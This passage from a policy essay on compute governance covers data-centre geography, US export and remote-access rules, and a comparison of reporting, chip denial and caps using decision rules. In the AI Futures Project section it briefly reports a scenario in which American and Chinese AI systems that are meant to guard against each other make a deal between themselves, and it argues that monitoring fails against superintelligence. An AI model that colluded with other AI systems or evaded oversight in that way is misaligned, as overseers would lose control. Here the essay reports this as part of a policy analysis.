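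Heim and colleagues replied that a regulator could rely mostly on the usage records that cloud providers already keep, without reading customers' code or data. Governments already impose similar duties on other businesses. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it.

But a customer who trusts a cloud provider with its billing records has not agreed to share them with a government or a chip supplier. The reply also works only if the rule is limited to very large customers. No private person or university laboratory would rent enough compute to train a model using 10^26 operations, but the January 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of every size. Looking for malicious individuals therefore greatly reduces ordinary people's privacy, whereas monitoring frontier training barely affects it.

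### Countries without AI data centres

A government can most easily enforce rules on data centres in its own territory, but most countries have none where a large cloud company rents out AI chips. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where such data centres are. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer menus of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres in one area.

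Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the AI chips they looked for. China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, were in the United States. They called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with neither "Compute Deserts".

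*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, later applied the same method to nine providers, three of them European, which together had about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study counted 225 cloud regions and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22 and the EU 27. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips that could only run models. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

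The two counts do not show a reliable trend. The first found one region each in Argentina, Chile and Peru, all offering a chip from 2017, so some of the changes may come from what the researchers counted rather than what companies built. Both counts also leave out private data centres and smaller local providers. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the main limitation is that the method shows which chips are available but not how many. For example, China has 17% of the regions in the later count, but Epoch's figures imply that it had about 8% or 9% of the world's AI compute.

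Hawkins and colleagues also asked who owns the data centres and who supplies the chips. If Amazon runs a data centre in Frankfurt with Nvidia chips, the site is in Germany but both companies are American. They found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres owned by their own companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, estimated that American companies operate 48% of the projects, weighted by investment. A country can therefore host a data centre whose operator must obey a foreign government's orders.

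Some supporters of compute governance count this dependence as an advantage. Egan and Heim wrote that it was in America's interest for AI developers to keep renting compute from cloud companies, most of which are American, and to rely on American software, because the US government could then oversee them more easily.

The US government can quickly cut off foreign customers' access to AI, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch off its two newest models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The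 department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The order applied to models, not chips, but a cloud company's foreign customers would also lose access if the government told it to stop serving them.

Brookings (2026) proposes "managed interdependence" as a practical alternative to self-sufficiency. A country would work out where it depends on others, spread its purchases among several suppliers and partners, and adopt technical standards that make it easier to switch. This would help a country whose cloud provider cut it off. It would help much less with chips, because French cloud companies also buy Nvidia chips, and the United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with its technology.

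Few countries without data centres are building their own. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, found that more infrastructure projects were announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, but the Middle East and East Asia accounted for more than 80% of the investment it tracked.

Compute governance can also give smaller countries power they would otherwise lack. Lehdonvirta and colleagues pointed out that a state with no leading AI developer and no large market may still be able to regulate the data centres on its soil. Malaysia seems to be trying this. In November its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). However, Malaysia is not entirely free to choose, because under the US rule countries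 that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions. The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Brazil, the only South American country in the later count, unless the buyer is an exempt American company.

### Five guardrails and the rules in force

Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails against these harms:

- **Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing.** By their estimate, data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, so a rule can ignore nearly all computers.
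- **Protect privacy.** Regulators should ask for as little as possible. In future, a chip might reveal only whether a computation obeyed the rules, much as nuclear inspectors have used "information barriers" to check a warhead without learning its design.
- **Act in advance only when the harm justifies it.** Fines and lawsuits are usually better, but they fail when the damage is too great for anyone to repay.
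- **Review the controls at least once a year.** Officials should check whether the thresholds are too loose or too strict, and whether the rules are achieving their aims.
- **Put safeguards in law.** Legislators should limit what regulators can demand and from whom. Public comment, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports would help to prevent abuse.

The table compares two measures in force by late 2026 with these guardrails. The judgements are open to argument.

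| Guardrail | US remote-access rule | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale computing | Partly. The worldwide limit starts at 758 H100s, but small orders appear to need a licence in five countries | Yes. It starts at 10^26 operations |
| Protect privacy | Partly. It asks who owns customers, not what data they use, but suppliers may see the answers | Mostly. The duties concern developers, not their customers |
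| Act in advance only when justified | Doubtful. It restricts ordinary commercial work as well as military work | Mostly. It addresses catastrophic risks through plans and reports, without a ban |
| Review every year | No fixed yearly review is apparent | Yes for the definitions, from 2027 |
| Put safeguards in law | Weak. It took effect before the public could comment | Stronger. The legislature set the duties and thresholds |

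The remote-access rule does worst when it denies people chips, and this matters most because denial does more damage than asking for a report. A small research group in Brazil shows the problem with the first guardrail. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the new licences cover advanced chips for all end users in the five countries, apart from the exemption for American companies. BIS also abolished the exception for small orders. The group may therefore need Washington's permission to buy a single server, even though it could never train a frontier model on one.

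BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a company just by telling it that certain chips pose an unacceptable risk. The June order to Anthropic took a similar form. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government never published that order. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the danger justified it. The abandoned control on model weights had at least set a public threshold. Secrecy may sometimes be necessary, such as to hide how officials learned of a threat, but an independent body could still review such orders in private.

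Outside review of export rules exists, but it can be slow. The GAO issued its decision on the AI Diffusion Rule a year after the government promised not to enforce the rule. The EU's AI Act gives developers a more direct remedy by letting them contest how regulators classify a model.

### Reporting, denial and caps

The three harms arise to different degrees depending on whether a government asks for information about compute, refuses access to it or limits the total amount. The ratings in the table are inferences from the cases above.

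| Measure | Concentration | Surveillance | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Low, if small companies are exempt | High, if the duty reaches small customers or the records spread | Low, unless a foreign government receives the records |
| Denial | Medium. Exempt companies gain customers | Medium. Suppliers must find out who is behind each customer | High. A foreign government can withdraw access |
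| Caps | High. Existing owners keep their lead, and whoever allocates new chips gains power | Low for individuals, higher for companies and states that must reveal their totals | High for countries that start with few chips, unless they help to set the shares |

Reporting is the easiest of the three to reverse. A government can repeal a reporting duty and delete the records, although it cannot recover information that has already leaked. Licensing is harder to reverse, because a company that failed because it could not get chips will not return when the rules change.

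The objections to a measure depend on which risk it is meant to reduce. Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report on their customers. If the aim is to stop misuse, the reports must name people and cover small accounts, so the main objection is the loss of privacy. A regulator worried about accidents can ignore small accounts but will ask a few developers for training plans and safety tests, which are valuable trade secrets. If the aim is to enforce a limit shared by rival countries, the reports need only give totals, but a foreign government can learn from them how much computing power the country has.

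For the same reason, the guardrails suit some of these purposes better than others. Leaving out small-scale computing barely weakens supervision of frontier training or enforcement of a national limit, but it exempts most of the people whom a rule against misuse is meant to find. A chip that reveals only whether a training run stayed below a threshold would protect trade secrets very well, but it could not show whether the customer was a criminal.

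## Is compute governance a sound choice when nobody knows which risk is largest?

Governments have to choose among reporting duties, denials and caps before anyone knows which kind of risk will do the most harm. A measure that works well against misuse may do nothing about a race between developers, or may speed it up. Asking experts which risk is largest reduces this uncertainty less than one might hope.

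### What experts fear most

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Experts rated the severity of risks in their own field from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses).

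Three risks tied for first place with an average of 3.49: weapons and cyberattacks (misuse), competitive dynamics (structural), and "dangerous capabilities", which fits no single kind because it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures. The experts estimated that, if companies and governments took no further measures, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% each for competitive dynamics and misaligned AI. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15% to 27.5%, includes both of the other estimates.

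When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, no risk appeared in more than 27% of the answers. They also expected "pragmatic" measures to cut the chance of catastrophe to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 7% for competitive dynamics. But the survey did not define those measures, so the estimates are not evidence for or against controls on computing power. The estimates are also averages of personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

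### Three ways to choose

The most familiar rule is to pick the measure with the highest expected value. For each measure, a government multiplies the benefit in each possible case by the probability of that case and adds up the results. This requires probabilities, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where no particular set of probabilities can be justified.

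Minimax regret is a decision rule that does not require probabilities. A measure's regret in a given case is how much less it achieves than the best available measure would have. The government finds each measure's largest regret across the cases and picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) traces the literature on the rule to Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage in the 1950s. The rule can favour strong action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy and, as the title indicates, recommends faster cuts.

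A government can also start with a measure that is easy to change and that helps it learn which risk it faces.

The following example is invented. The first three columns of numbers show the benefit of each measure if misuse, accidents or structural risk turns out to be the largest risk. "Public defences" here means work such as repairing hospital computer systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

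| Measure | Misuse | Accident | Structural | Average at equal odds | Average at 60/20/20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Denying chips to rivals | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Mutual cap | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Stronger public defences | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the cap has the highest expected value. If misuse has a 60% chance of dominating and the others 20% each, defences have the highest expected value. Reporting is the best choice under minimax regret. Its largest regret is 3, under misuse, where it achieves 2 and denial would have achieved 5. The cap's largest regret is 5, also under misuse.

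Expected value is very sensitive to the odds. Suppose accidents and structural risk are always equally likely. The cap is then best as long as the chance that misuse dominates is below 43%, reporting is best from 43% to 50%, defences from 50% to 71%, and denial above that. The expert survey can't settle the choice. Scaling its figures of 21%, 17% and 17% to add up to 100% gives misuse 38%, which favours the cap. Using the top of the interval for weapons and cyberattacks gives misuse 45%, which favours reporting. (This is generous to the survey, since the chance of a catastrophe is not the same thing as the chance that a risk dominates.)

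Minimax regret also has a weakness, because the choice can depend on a measure that nobody picks. If China refuses a mutual cap, the best available results become 5, 4 and 3. The results of reporting and defences stay the same, but the largest regret for defences falls to 2 while that for reporting remains 3, so the rule now favours defences.

A government can adopt both reporting and defences. If their benefits added up, the two together would score 6, 6 and 4, at least as good as the best single measure in every case. The benefits would probably overlap somewhat, but defenders could also use reports on new models to learn what to prepare for. Money and political attention are the main limits on combining them.

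### What waiting is worth

To illustrate the third rule, suppose a government starts with reporting, learns halfway through the period which risk dominates, and then switches to the best measure for that risk. If each risk is equally likely to dominate, this approach averages 3 in the first half and 5 in the second, or 4 overall. An immediate cap averages 3.3 throughout, so waiting is better.

But this assumes that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. If a catastrophe in the first half would wipe out all the later benefits, and an immediate cap would prevent it, waiting is better only if the chance of that catastrophe is below about 27%. The government also has to be able to switch, and published model weights or a large Chinese chip industry could make that harder.

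Some writers on AI policy have proposed more systematic versions of this approach. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post, suggests simulating thousands of scenarios instead of preparing for the few most likely ones, and looking for policies that do well in nearly all of the simulations or can be adjusted as events unfold. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, recommends similar methods for comparing policies that have several goals. Both mainly describe methods, and a simulation can't supply the missing facts. Someone still has to decide, for example, how strongly an export ban spurs a rival.

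Ball gives a practical reason to prefer rules that are easy to change. He thinks governments may need much broader or much lighter rules once the transition to advanced AI is over, and that nobody can predict which. He would also attach duties to frontier companies instead of individual models, because companies are a more stable target. A reporting duty designed this way would stay useful through more kinds of technical change.

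### Three justifications do not make a measure robust

Chip denial shows why a long list of reasons can mislead. In the table, it does worst of the four options when the framings are equally likely, and it has by far the largest regret. Yet its supporters can give a reason for it under each framing, saying that it keeps weapons from a hostile state, gives American developers time to be careful, and leaves fewer competitors to reach an agreement. Denial does help against misuse, but it does harm if the race is the main problem.

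A justification shows only that a measure could help in some way. A robust measure must help on balance, or at least do little net damage, whichever risk is largest, though it can still be a poor use of money. Reporting and defences pass this test because they have no negative entries in the table. The cap also passes, but only barely, because it does nothing against misuse.

### The case for resilience

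Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed almost the same test in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They accept that they may be wrong and want policies that would be "helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions failed.

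Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value calculations for AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so they give personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a compromise between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't would work. Publishing model weights, for example, spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release a system nobody can control if it is not.

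Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks, failures and surprises. They call much of what they recommend "no regret" policy because it would help whichever view of AI is right: early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders to adopt AI. They admit that some of their other recommendations, including promoting open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

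"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, its term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open weights. It argues that enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. If only a few companies had powerful models, a flaw in one of them would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread because so many machines ran Windows. Governments that counted on scarcity would also be badly prepared when someone leaked the weights.

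Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restrictions on a model are a poor defence against misuse, because harm often depends on context the model lacks. An email that persuades someone to click on a link could be marketing or fraud. Spam filters and secure browsers stop many fraudulent emails, whether a person or a model wrote them.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic case but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary government powers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan are less critical of chip export controls than before. They call the controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, but say restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They would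 use those months to build better defences for places like schools, hospitals and power grids.

They add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is true of copying a finished model but much less true of training one. Their original analysis also excluded military AI, which is BIS's main reason for the controls on China. Their argument therefore counts against chip denial as a defence against criminals and terrorists, but has little bearing on denying chips to a rival's army.

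Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience also has a practical weakness. It requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to act on warnings, and they say the US federal government is not known for doing this well. An export rule, by contrast, needs only one agency. The table's scores for defences hold only if a government manages to build them.

### If there is only one chance

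The AI Futures Project gives the fullest reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Some of the group's members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The group agrees that monitoring and layered defences are valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as humans, but it expects these measures to fail against much more capable systems. Protections against ordinary fraud assume an opponent with limited skill and patience. The group compares relying on them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on a good password against a foreign intelligence service.

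Resilience has a serious problem under the accident framing, because giving defenders better AI would not help if that AI were misaligned as well. In the group's worst scenario, the American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal between themselves.

The AI Futures Project also objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because research may yet show that the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project points out that people could have said much the same about a COVID-19 pandemic in early March 2020, when nobody had proved that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. Society can often learn from its failures, but the group wants to prepare for a world with "exactly one chance" to handle the largest risk.

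The table gives the cap a benefit of 6 if accidents dominate, but if an accident could mean losing control of AI for good, preventing it would be worth far more. Once the figure exceeds 9, the cap replaces reporting as the minimax regret choice. Narayanan and Kapoor could dispute the cap's score of 0 under misuse. If a cap slowed the tools that defenders need, it might score −3, and reporting would then beat it at equal odds too, by 3 to 2.3. The two camps disagree at least as much about what each measure would do as about probabilities.

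The COVID comparison shows that it can be reasonable to act on a threat before proof arrives. It helps less in choosing a response, because a restriction aimed at a superintelligence could still do harm if none appeared. The AI Futures Project answers that treaties and limits on large companies involve fewer trade-offs than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. If the United States and China both slowed down, the risks of misalignment and of concentrated power would both fall, and open-source developers would gain ground on the largest companies. This is plausible for a treaty that restrains the leading companies, but a cap based on existing chip holdings could protect them instead.

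Members of the two camps have since written *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build the expertise to follow AI progress. They also agree that it would be dangerous for AI to improve very rapidly in secret. They don't endorse any particular compute threshold, and a government could choose which developers to cover in some other way. But people who disagree so deeply about the future want the same information made available, which is good evidence that reporting passes the test.

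### Applying the test

The table applies the test to the main compute measures. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about each tool.

| Measure | If misuse dominates | If accidents dominate | If structural risk dominates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by large developers | Some help, by warning defenders | Helps, if someone acts on the reports | Little alone, but any shared limit needs the figures | Passes |
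| Customer checks on large rentals | Some help, mainly against states and front companies | Little, unless they reveal training runs | Little | Passes, with a small benefit |
| Export denial | May slow state programmes | Helps only if the leader uses its lead for caution | Could ease the race or worsen it | Unproven |
| Mutual cap | Little, and may slow defenders | Helps, if danger grows with compute | Helps, if all serious rivals comply | Passes only if it holds |

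Reporting ranks well, and its ranking depends little on contested facts. It is weakest against misuse, where the warning may come too late or not at all. The reports are also useless if officials ignore them, and do some harm if leaked.

Customer checks are a sound choice only if they are limited to large customers, because checking everyone would sacrifice too much privacy. The US rule of November 2026 uses the checks to decide who may have chips at all, which means much of its effect has to be judged as denying access to chips.

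The ranking of export denial depends most on disputed facts, such as whether American developers would use a longer lead to work on safety and whether China would have raced just as hard without the controls. If both are true, and fewer competitors also make an agreement easier, denial might score 5, 4 and 3 instead of 5, 1 and −3. Its average at equal odds would then be 4 and its largest regret only 2, so it would beat the other three measures under both rules. But the evidence that all three conditions hold is thin.

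The main dispute about the cap is whether rivals could catch each other cheating. If a failed cap did neither good nor harm, the cap would need a more than 90% chance of holding for its expected value at equal odds to exceed that of reporting. If it failed because one country cheated while the other slowed down, the result could be worse than no cap, and the required chance would be higher. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI system would end human control might accept a much lower chance of success. Better verification would make the cap more attractive to both camps, and a government can work on verification without first deciding which camp is right.
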